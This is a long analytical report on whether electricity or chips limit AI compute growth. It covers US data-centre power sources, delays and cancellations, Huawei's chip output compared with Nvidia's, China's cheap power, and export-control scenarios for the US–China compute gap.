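- Gas turbines. GE Vernova planned to make 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens planned 22 GW a year, rising to more than 30 GW by 2028. The two companies would make more than 200 GW by 2030.
- Solar. At the 2024 rate of 40 GW a year, installers would add 200 GW in five years. Epoch divides this by five to get the data-centre capacity it could support, which leaves 40 GW.
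- Flexible demand. Epoch uses the Duke University estimate of 76 GW.

Epoch expects delays of months rather than years, because the total supply is far above 100 GW and AI companies are willing to pay a premium for power.

Much of the gas turbine capacity will go to other buyers, as Epoch acknowledges. American customers provided about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If each company makes half of the 200 GW and sells the same share of its turbines to American customers, they get 40 + 20 = 60 GW. That is plausible because it falls within the forecasts CSIS cites for new American gas capacity by 2030, which range from nearly 30 GW to more than 70 GW. Planners would count on about 80% of the 60 GW at peak demand, or 48 GW. If AI companies get half of that, which is a guess, they have 24 GW. GE Vernova said that only a small portion of its backlog was for data centres, while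 AI accounted for about 65% of Siemens's latest orders.

Solar shrinks in the same way. At PJM's 13%, 200 GW of panels count for 26 GW, and half of that is 13 GW.

| Source | Epoch AI's total to 2030 | Under the stricter assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines | More than 200 GW, worldwide | 24 GW |
| Solar | 40 GW | 13 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW | Unproven at this scale |

American AI already had about 22 GW at the end of 2025, if its share of the world's 30 GW matched its 72% share of compute. Reaching 100 GW would take another 78 GW, and gas and solar would supply only 37 GW of that by the stricter totals. The other 41 GW would have to come from flexible demand or from sources outside the table, such as Mitsubishi's turbines, batteries, small gas engines and coal plants that stay open longer than planned. AI companies could also outbid other buyers for turbines, as Epoch expects,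 but that would leave those buyers short.

Flexible demand is therefore essential to Epoch's case, but it is also the part least tested in practice. Google has agreed to cut its electricity use at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee, but Epoch itself says it is hard to know what happens at close to 100 GW. CSIS's claim that there is no spare capacity is compatible with the Duke estimate, because CSIS is describing the peak and Norris and colleagues are describing the many hours when demand is lower. Which description applies to data centres depends on whether they will actually switch off when asked.

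CSIS and Epoch also disagree less about gas than it seems. CSIS warned in 2025 that a project ordering a turbine that year was unlikely to be running before 2030. Epoch points out that small turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 months for large, efficient plants. The small turbines can cost over 50% more.

100 GW by 2030 looks achievable, but only if AI companies take supply from other users or cut their demand on a scale that nobody has tried. At 160 GW or more, Epoch's argument would be much weaker.

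### What companies had built by late 2026

The largest AI data centers in the United States are still growing quickly, which suggests that power is not yet a severe limit. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put the leading site, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at 1,037 megawatts in November, followed by xAI's Colossus 2 at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene at 824. These figures are for IT power, which supplies the computing hardware and excludes cooling. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

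Sites now under construction fall slightly behind the trend. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028. Capacity that doubled every ten months from 1,037 megawatts in November 2026 would reach that level by October 2027, six to eight months earlier. That gap is not much larger than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates. About 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and a factor of 1.4 equals nearly five months of growth.

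No site on Epoch's list comes close to the 5 GW that Anthropic expected a training run to need in 2028. OpenAI has leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company, so a bigger site may follow (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Developers can also train one model across several data centres linked by fibre-optic cable, and Ostrovsky expects them to do so if single sites become too small.

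Stargate, the $500 billion programme of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, shows how data centre builders get their electricity. The table is based on Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), last updated in April. The capacity figures include cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Planned capacity | Main source of power | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid | Late 2026 |
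| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new plants and storage built by SB Energy | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and batteries | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Local utility, with batteries | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid | Unknown |

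Only Abilene was running in April, at about 0.3 GW. Epoch AI had first estimated 0.6 GW but halved its figure after a statement by Oracle. Satellite images are better evidence of buildings than of working servers. By November the site had 824 MW of IT power, which implies about 1.15 GW in total with Epoch's usual allowance for overheads. Abilene was therefore on schedule and close to its planned size.

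xAI offers the best evidence of how fast a company can go if it avoids the grid. It opened a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky. That is only about a seventh of New Carlisle's IT power, but the company went on to install turbines with a combined capacity of 1.5 GW at its two sites near Memphis, by the count in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. Part of the speed came from running turbines before they had permits. The turbines reportedly lacked pollution controls, and researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide rose sharply in nearby neighbourhoods. Other companies may not find regulators so tolerant.

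xAI is also unusual. Over 18 months, developers finished four data centres with their own power plants, 2 GW in all, and xAI had three-quarters of it. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found 59 data centres with about 90 GW of capacity that planned to do the same. Most of that is still on paper.

### Late and cancelled projects

The most widely repeated figure on delays comes from Sightline Climate (2026), which sells data on energy projects. In March it estimated that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due worldwide in 2026 would not open that year. Developers had scheduled at least 16 GW, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Latitude Media (2026) reports that a quarter of the projects had not disclosed their power source. Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, attributes the same estimate to another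 firm, Currence, but every number matches Sightline's, so the article is not independent evidence.

SemiAnalysis disputed the figure in June in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026). It wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction in the United States. It argued that Sightline mostly counts big public announcements, many from developers with no financing, equipment or grid agreement. Over six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for data centres that North American cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

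SemiAnalysis sells a competing data service, and its stable forecast does not show that buildings are being finished on time. The forecast may already have allowed for delays, in which case it would not change when they happened. But the point about announcements is convincing. In April, companies were asking to connect more than 410 GW of large users to the main Texas grid, nearly five times its record demand.

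Even if Sightline is right that 30–50% of capacity additions will miss the end of the year, the national effect is modest. If AI's power capacity would have doubled in a year with every project on time, it would instead grow by 50–70%, putting the industry three to five months behind. Sightline's forecast is therefore compatible with Epoch's "months, not years."

Many delays have little to do with electricity. The cloud company Nebius planned to have 100 megawatts running in New Jersey by the end of 2025 but had about 25, because suppliers delivered late and installing the cooling equipment took longer than constructing the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute delays at Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, to permits, weather, construction problems and a redesign for new Nvidia hardware.

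Power did delay Stargate's New Mexico site. The developers wanted to run it on two separate gas plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just below the 250 tons at which stricter federal rules apply. State officials found the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April Oracle gave up the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit much less but still need gas. The state land office had already refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and in May FERC opened a full review of the route. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis does not expect first power until 2029, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) still projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the end of 2028. Generating power on site still requires government approval, and in this case the pipeline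 may delay the project by two years.

Heatmap counts more than 100 projects, worth over $260 billion, that developers cancelled in 2026 after local opposition. At $30–60 billion per gigawatt, those projects would total roughly 4 to 9 GW. According to SemiAnalysis, nearly all the projects that opponents stop are at an early stage, with no equipment on order, so they would have added no compute in 2026 but could have added some in 2028 or later.

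SemiAnalysis was also dismissive of state and local bans, which in June mostly affected places with few data centres. But in the autumn, Texas paused approvals of data-centre gas plants for two months. Texas has more than a third of the projects in a BloombergNEF count of such plants, according to Fortune (2026). Approvals resumed in November, and within days OpenAI's Shackelford County site had a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. Its earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs.

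Texas has permitted a total of about 26 GW for data centres, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised to pause all new data-centre permits after she takes office on 19 January, though she says she cannot stop projects that already have permits. Epoch expected all American AI data centres to need about 26 GW by late 2027, so her pause would mainly affect later years. Companies are still taking the politics seriously. After the November elections, OpenAI discussed revising its capacity expectations for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

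### Whether chips are scarcer than power

Chip companies reported shortages throughout the second half of 2026. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in December that the company had no spare wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that Wei blamed a lack of chipmaking equipment and singled out the heads of the suppliers ASML, Lam Research and Applied Materials. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) reports that Broadcom is short of wafers, optical components and circuit boards. In July, Chen (2026), in *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*, found that TSMC's capacity for advanced production and packaging was still tight. Nvidia reported in August that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $96.2 billion, but AsiaAI.FYI's *Nvidia's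 Supply Constraints* (2026) describes memory and packaging as threats to further growth.

These companies have interests too. Wei had reason to direct his customers' complaints elsewhere, and Nvidia's customers order earlier if they believe chips are scarce. *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers* (Yu, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in the same Taiwanese trade publication less than four weeks before Chen's article. Yu's concern was whether electricity could arrive on time and be carbon-free around the clock. Many AI companies have been willing to drop the carbon-free requirement, as the gas plants in Texas show.

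The chip market provides a better test. If power were the tighter limit nationally, unused chips would pile up, buyers would order fewer and prices would fall. Instead, orders grew and prices for existing GPUs rose. However, no company publishes a count of its idle chips, and the statements from Microsoft and CSIS about unpowered chips date from 2025.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in one quarter. At Epoch's figure of $30 billion of computing hardware per gigawatt, that would equip about 3 GW of data centres, or roughly 12 GW a year. If only 8 to 11 GW of data centres opened worldwide in 2026, as Sightline's estimate implies, there would be no room for 1 to 4 GW of Nvidia's chips each year, besides the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Buyers would be unlikely to keep doubling their orders in that situation, so Sightline probably missed many sites.

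Powered buildings are scarce as well. Introl reports that only 1% of American data-centre space is vacant and that large cloud companies have already committed to 92% of what is under construction. A company would certainly lease an extra gigawatt of capacity in Northern Virginia, but most of the chips to fill it would come from other sites, because TSMC can't make more in 2026. The supply of chips therefore limits total American compute this year, while power limits where and when particular sites open.

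This could change by 2028. Nvidia is spending billions to expand six of its suppliers, and Uko (2026) reports in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* that the extra capacity will arrive from 2027 through 2028. By then developers will have used many of the quickest sources of power, and new state limits may be in force. SemiAnalysis says GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold their main electrical equipment three to four years ahead, so a company that wants more power in 2028 has to order most of the equipment now.

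### Building in the Gulf

American companies can also install their chips in countries where power is easier to get. Gulf states have gas, land and money to invest, and they want AI data centres. In 2025, for example, the Saudi developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, a planned city on the Red Sea. The first 300 MW will open in 2028, according to Epoch AI.

The $5 billion is small for a 1.5 GW project. At Epoch AI's average of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware, it would pay for little more than the first 300 megawatts, without any chips. Neom's first phase would take about three years from the agreement, whereas the largest AI data centres have gone from empty land to operation in under two, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could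 slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably would not stop the growth of compute.

A Gulf data centre also needs American permission for its chips. The 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that Washington considered allowing into the United Arab Emirates would fill nearly 7,000 racks and need about 1 GW of new power each year, including cooling. If BIS refused the licence, the new power plants would have no chips to supply. The older licence requirements for Gulf states have applied again since November 2026, so a company that moves a project from Ohio to Abu Dhabi avoids the wait for a utility connection in Ohio but needs a licence from BIS. Washington can delay that licence or attach conditions to it, which gives it more direct control over a gigawatt of AI chips in Abu Dhabi than over one in Ohio.

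## What China shows: ample electricity, too few advanced chips

China is the closest thing to a test of the two levers. It generates more electricity and is adding capacity faster than any other country, while US export controls restrict both the chips it can buy and the equipment it could use to make its own. By Epoch AI's count, China has about a tenth of the world's compute, whereas it should have the most if electricity were usually the scarcer input.

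### How much electricity China has

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of about 1,210 GW and 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race*, 2026). At the end of October 2026 its power plants had a combined capacity of 4,160 GW, 10.9% more than a year earlier (official data in Yicai, *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%*, 2026). The average plant ran for 2,406 hours in the first ten months of the year, about a third of the time. Wind and solar make up nearly half of the capacity and lower this average, but the average also fell by 214 hours from the year before, which suggests that China is building plants faster than it needs them.

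China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*, a Bloomberg story on Energy Connects, forecasts more than 3,400 GW of additions over five years, almost six times the American figure. The government's plan for 2026–2030 is much lower, at 1,500 GW. That would be slower than the 2025 pace, but it is still more than the European Union's installed capacity.

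Computing centres of all kinds used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, less than 2% of China's electricity consumption. The National Energy Administration expects them to use 800 billion in 2030, or about 6%, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say*. The increase is equivalent to 72 GW of continuous demand. The government seems to welcome it, as the new energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for surplus wind and solar power (Ma 2026, *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*). The largest clusters are in regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where wind and solar plants often have to cut their output because the grid can't use all their power.

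### What data centres pay for it

Data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, pay 0.30–0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is 4.4 to 5.2 US cents, compared with the 8.34 cents Epoch AI assumes for a typical American site. An operator in Horinger, a data-centre district near the regional capital Hohhot, told China Daily in 2025 that it paid 0.32 yuan. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* puts the price in Hohhot at about 0.36 yuan.

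Power costs more in some parts of China. Prices range from 0.3 to 0.7 yuan, or more than 10 cents at the top, according to Caixin Global's *Expert Calls for Electricity-Computing Integration to Build China’s AI Edge* (2026). Bank of America analysts cited in The Daily Star's *China’s power edge brings mixed AI blessings* say China's industrial electricity bills are on average 30% lower than American ones.

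The savings claimed for data centres in Ulanqab need checking. An Alibaba Cloud manager quoted in Yicai Global's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* said that a data centre there saves 5 billion yuan ($741.5 million) a year compared with one of the same size in another city. Caixin Global gives that figure for a 1 GW site. But a site that draws a full gigawatt all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, so the saving would have to be 0.57 yuan per kilowatt-hour, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest electricity prices in Caixin's range. Lower cooling costs may account for some of the excess.

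Some data centres pay even less because of subsidies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres, provided they used Chinese chips (summarised in Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills*, 2025). Halving a price of 0.32 yuan leaves about 2.4 cents. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the provinces involved. The subsidies followed complaints from technology companies that chips from Huawei and Cambricon used more power than Nvidia's (Trivium China, 2025).

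### Full grids in the east, idle machines in the west

Chinese data centres can also wait years for the grid. In the northern part of Hebei province, next to Beijing, data centres use more than 10% of the electricity. An official at the grid company there told Yicai Global that connecting a data centre to a high-voltage substation takes at least three to five years. That is about as long as the network upgrades in the Ohio example. The grid company has tried flexible demand, and during an evening peak in August, 11 computing centres freed more than 100 megawatts within about ten minutes.

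Since 2022, the government has responded by moving computing to where the power is, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The results so far are poor, according to *Abundant electricity isn’t enough*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. Provincial officials competed to attract data centres and built too many, often without the fibre-optic links, skilled staff or local customers they needed. Some western sites use only 20–30% of their capacity, against an official target of 60%. Caixin Global also reports GPU utilisation below 30%.

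China can have idle machines in Guizhou and a queue for Huawei's best chips at the same time because many of its underused data centres were built for ordinary computing or hold small batches of incompatible chips. No one can combine these into a cluster that would train a large model. Beijing could still get more compute from the idle machines, and export controls could not block it. Raising utilisation from 30% to 60% would double the work that the existing chips do, but it would take better software and networks.

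### Counting Huawei's chips from space

Inner Mongolia also has one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei began building in Horinger in October 2023. Chinese companies publish little about such sites, so Epoch AI worked out the site's compute from satellite images. Cottier and Bye (2026) explain the method in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Cottier and Bye counted the cooling towers and chillers on and around each building and identified their types and sizes. From this they calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, which limits how much power the computers inside can draw, since nearly all of that power turns into heat. They left out the campus's North zone because its buildings had too little cooling for AI servers. The remaining four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

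Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite is recording the different colours. Three of the four buildings were running by August, and they expect the last to start by December.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter use four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power now in use at 170 megawatts, well below 286 megawatts, because one building has yet to open and only about 76% of the racks in the district are occupied.

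When Cottier and Bye published their study, Horinger had roughly 7% as much compute as Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That share fell to about 5.5% on 27 November, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* raised the American site's total to 1.475 million H100-equivalents.

The estimate for Horinger is very uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The chip types, the four-month lag and the occupancy rate are all assumptions. The total would change if Huawei had saved its newest chips for its own campus or sent them to customers first. Still, the top of the interval is only a tenth of Colossus 2's latest figure.

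Horinger may not be China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus possibly used by ByteDance has 123,000 H100-equivalents on 221 megawatts, and projects 388,000 on 700 megawatts by the third quarter of 2027. Even then, it would have only about a quarter of Colossus 2's current computing capacity.

Colossus 2 has about 5.6 times Horinger's IT power but 14 to 18 times its compute, so it gets roughly three times as much compute from each megawatt. Horinger therefore has both fewer chips and less efficient ones, even though its region has some of the cheapest electricity in the world.

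### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI published a detailed study of its output and plans in September 2026. The best-known result is that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less compute than Nvidia. This refers to chips made in 2026, not to all the compute that each country has installed. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, break it down as follows:

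| | Huawei, 2026 | Nvidia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak 4-bit operations per second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast by its specifications. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the total computing power of Huawei's chips is only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei's chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, and had to go back to Nvidia's.

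Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory limits the number of chips. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory in the last months of 2024, before the American memory controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to finish its share this year. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 430,000 use the remaining stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025, and another 80,000 use memory smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, mostly by CXMT. The other 750,000 are 950PR chips, which probably use a slower and cheaper type of memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs less memory speed than generating answers.

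A third of Huawei's 2026 chips therefore depend on foreign memory that it is not supposed to be able to buy. To estimate what Huawei could do without it, Epoch AI compared Nvidia's whole output with the chips that Huawei could make from Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone. The gap is then

gap in compute = gap in usable memory × gap in compute per gigabyte of memory

or about 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 in 2026, and 11 × 9 ≈ 100 in 2028.

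The two factors correspond roughly to two export controls. The memory controls account for much of the first factor, which shrinks quickly as CXMT expands its production of high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to a projected 100,000 in 2028. The controls on chipmaking equipment matter more for the second factor, which grows because Nvidia's processors improve faster than Chinese ones. Without extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the Chinese foundry SMIC has to print each layer in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to, and Epoch AI expects that twofold disadvantage to last until at least 2030. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* adds that SMIC's yields, the share of chips that work, are poor for dies as large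 as the Ascend's.

The hundredfold gap in 2028 probably overstates Huawei's weakness, because the calculation leaves out smuggled memory and the slower memory that half of this year's chips use. But even when Epoch AI assumed an implausibly large amount of smuggling, ten times the domestic supply, Huawei reached only 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI's figures do not support the stronger claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei with less than half of Nvidia's output. A hundred times Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents is 88 million, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

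Huawei plans to improve everything it can without better lithography. It is putting more silicon into each package and designing its processors for low-precision arithmetic, and in September it moved up the release dates of some of its next chips. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should be the first Ascend chip to come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. By 2030 Huawei wants to stack layers of logic, which would fit more transistors into the same area. China can still import much of the equipment for this. Nvidia expects to stack logic two years earlier, with denser layers.

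Huawei is most competitive in linking chips together. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year and 15,488 next year, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. Distant chips in these systems share crowded connections, so the systems work well only when software keeps most traffic between nearby chips.

Huawei shelved plans in September to sell its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers wanted more than it could make, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, the version with fast memory, in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

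### Can cheap power replace efficient chips?

Some critics of export controls argue that cheap electricity can make up for bad chips. A chip that does a quarter as much work per kilowatt-hour is still worth running, at least for inference, if electricity costs less than a quarter as much. Data centres will then tend to go where the combined cost of chips and power is lowest.

On running costs alone, the subsidies are about the right size to offset the extra power that Huawei's current chips need. Horinger's chips are about a third as efficient as those in Colossus 2, so they break even if their electricity costs a third of the American price, or 2.8 cents. The ordinary price in Horinger is 4.7 cents, which is too high, but the full subsidy lowers it to about 2.4 cents.

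But the owner also has to buy the chips. The table compares the yearly cost of one H100-equivalent from each company, with the purchase price spread over five years. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for the 950DT, which has no official price, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The power figures come from Epoch AI's projection for Horinger's next building and from Colossus 2. Utilisation and cooling are the same as in Epoch AI's model of an American site.

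| Per H100-equivalent | Ascend 950DT in Inner Mongolia | Nvidia B300 in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips needed | 2 | 0.4 |
| Purchase, per year | $8,000 | $3,200 |
| IT power | 3.6 kW | 0.7 kW |
| Electricity price per kWh | 4.7 cents | 8.34 cents |
| Electricity, per year | $1,200 | $410 |
| Total, per year | $9,200 | $3,610 |

The subsidy would save $600 of the $9,200. Even if the electricity were free, the Chinese compute would cost more than twice as much. A Chinese company that could get B300s would be better off paying up to about $110,000 for each, nearly three times the normal price, than buying 950DTs. This largely explains why smuggling is profitable.

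The comparison is much closer for inference that depends on memory speed, such as writing long answers. Two 950DTs read from memory as fast as one B300 and cost the same. They need about twice the power, but cheap electricity can make up for this lower efficiency. At Inner Mongolian prices, their yearly electricity bill is only about $165 higher, and with the subsidy it is lower.

Electricity cannot replace chips, however. To match Nvidia's 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents, China would need about 46 million 950DTs, which would draw around 115 GW with cooling and other overheads. That is nearly a tenth of China's average generation, but China could plausibly build the power plants within a few years. Huawei, however, is making only 1.5 million chips of all types this year, about a thirtieth of the number needed. Those chips need only about 3 GW, well under 1% of the capacity that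 China added in 2025.

Defenders of the controls similarly reply that chips, unlike oil, don't flow to the highest bidder. A handful of companies make the best chips and the machines that produce them, and higher prices can't quickly create another ASML. Defenders add that the controls don't have to stop every chip, because with ten times as much compute, the United States can run ten times as many AI agents even when Chinese models are equally good. Critics answer that Chinese investment could remove the bottleneck within about a decade, and that the gains from AI will go mostly to whoever uses it best, wherever the chips are. Both sides could be right about different periods, but at least before 2030, the number of chips limits China far more than the cost of running them.

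### Why this is not a clean experiment

China also spends much less on AI than the United States. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. The Daily Star reports that Bernstein analysts expect Chinese firms to spend $147 billion on AI in 2027, less than Amazon's total capital spending that year. With a spending gap that large, China would have much less compute than the United States even if it could buy any chip.

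Low spending may be a result of the controls, since companies can't spend money on chips that no one will sell them. Another explanation, from Ma, is that Chinese technology companies rely partly on state-backed data centres. The government does not seem short of money for these. *A massive Chinese AI infrastructure push may lock Nvidia and AMD out* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $295 billion plan for a national network that would use mostly Chinese chips. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply a cost of roughly $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and at that rate the plan would pay for nearly 8 GW. Filling that capacity with chips like Horinger's would take more than four years of Huawei's output at the 2026 rate.

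Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names manufacturing and software as China's two bottlenecks, and describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented and unstable. Some of this weakness predates the export controls. The controls may also be helping to fix it, because developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have to find and report the faults in Huawei's.

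Beijing also makes the shortage worse on purpose. In September 2025 it banned certain Nvidia chips, and it has barred foreign AI chips from new data centres that receive state money, as Semafor reports. Its import restrictions reportedly held up 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which have about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Chinese leaders are apparently willing to give up that much compute now to secure a market for their own chipmakers. Because Chinese policy causes part of the country's 2026 chip shortage, lifting the American controls would not end it.

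## What export controls do to the gap between American and Chinese AI

If Beijing causes part of China's chip shortage, American controls account for only part of the compute gap. Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how the gap would change by 2030 under two American policies. The first is a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the largest American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington strictly enforces its limits on rental and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium thinks either policy has to begin by closing the uncontrolled routes to American chips. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent from Amazon under American supervision if they could still rent freely in Malaysia.

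Each policy has two results for 2030, one if Chinese chip production expands weakly and one if it expands strongly. The gap is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is located. The percentages give Chinese compute relative to American, which is the inverse of the gap.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
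|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American cloud companies | 7 to 1 (14%) | 5 to 1 (20%) | 3 to 1 (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 (8%) | 17 to 1 (6%) | 5 to 1 (20%) |

If smuggling, uncontrolled rental and H200 sales all continued, the 2027 gap would be 6 to 1. The 2027 results depend mainly on access to American chips, because new Chinese factories can't add much by then. Strict enforcement halves Chinese compute, but the rental deal barely changes it because legal rentals replace most of what the leaks supplied.

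By 2030, Chinese chip production matters about as much as access. Under strict enforcement, strong production raises Chinese compute from 6% of the American total to 20%, a gain of 14 points. Under the rental deal, it adds 13 points. Switching from strict enforcement to the rental deal adds 13 or 14 points, whether production is strong or weak. The fall from 17:1 to 5:1 represents about the same number of chips as the fall from 5:1 to 3:1, although it looks much larger. Rhodium's ratios are round numbers, so each of these gains could be off by several points.

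Chinese compute could keep growing even if the gap reached 17 to 1. If American compute doubled every year from 2027 to 2030, Chinese compute would grow nearly sixfold in the worst of these cases.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have deliberately left Chinese companies able to rent chips through the cloud, because this lets the government see what they are doing, preserves American firms' market share and gives the United States the option to withdraw access later. In Rhodium's weak-production case, ending the rentals in 2030 would widen the gap from 5:1 to 17:1 almost immediately. The threat of withdrawal is limited, however, because China would keep every model it had already trained on the rented chips.

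Rhodium thinks fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will probably produce a policy between the two.

### Why published ratios differ so much

*How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, projects a smaller gap than Rhodium's strict case. It puts the American advantage in compute at about 8 to 1 nationally and 10 to 1 between the two countries' top five developers. These ratios imply that the top five hold a share of national compute about a quarter larger in the United States than in China. If the American five had 75%, for example, the Chinese five would have 60%. The developer ratio is more useful for predicting who will train the best model, and the national ratio for predicting how much AI each economy can use.

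In an older count, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have only about three times as many AI chips as China at the end of 2025, 14.3 million to 4.6 million. (The paper also gives 4.8 million for China, but its components add up to 4.6 million.) This counts every chip as one, however fast it is. China's total included 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, which have about 15% of an H100's performance, as well as 1.9 million Huawei chips and 790,000 of Nvidia's older models for China. Even if every Huawei chip were a 910C and every older Nvidia chip matched an H100, the 4.6 million chips would equal only about 2.5 million H100s in performance.

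CSIS also left out both smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese firms rented abroad, which makes China look weaker. Rhodium includes the compute Chinese firms rent abroad, but it counts American compute only if it is installed in the United States. That leaves out American companies' data centres in places such as Indonesia and the Gulf, so Rhodium probably understates how much compute American firms can use.

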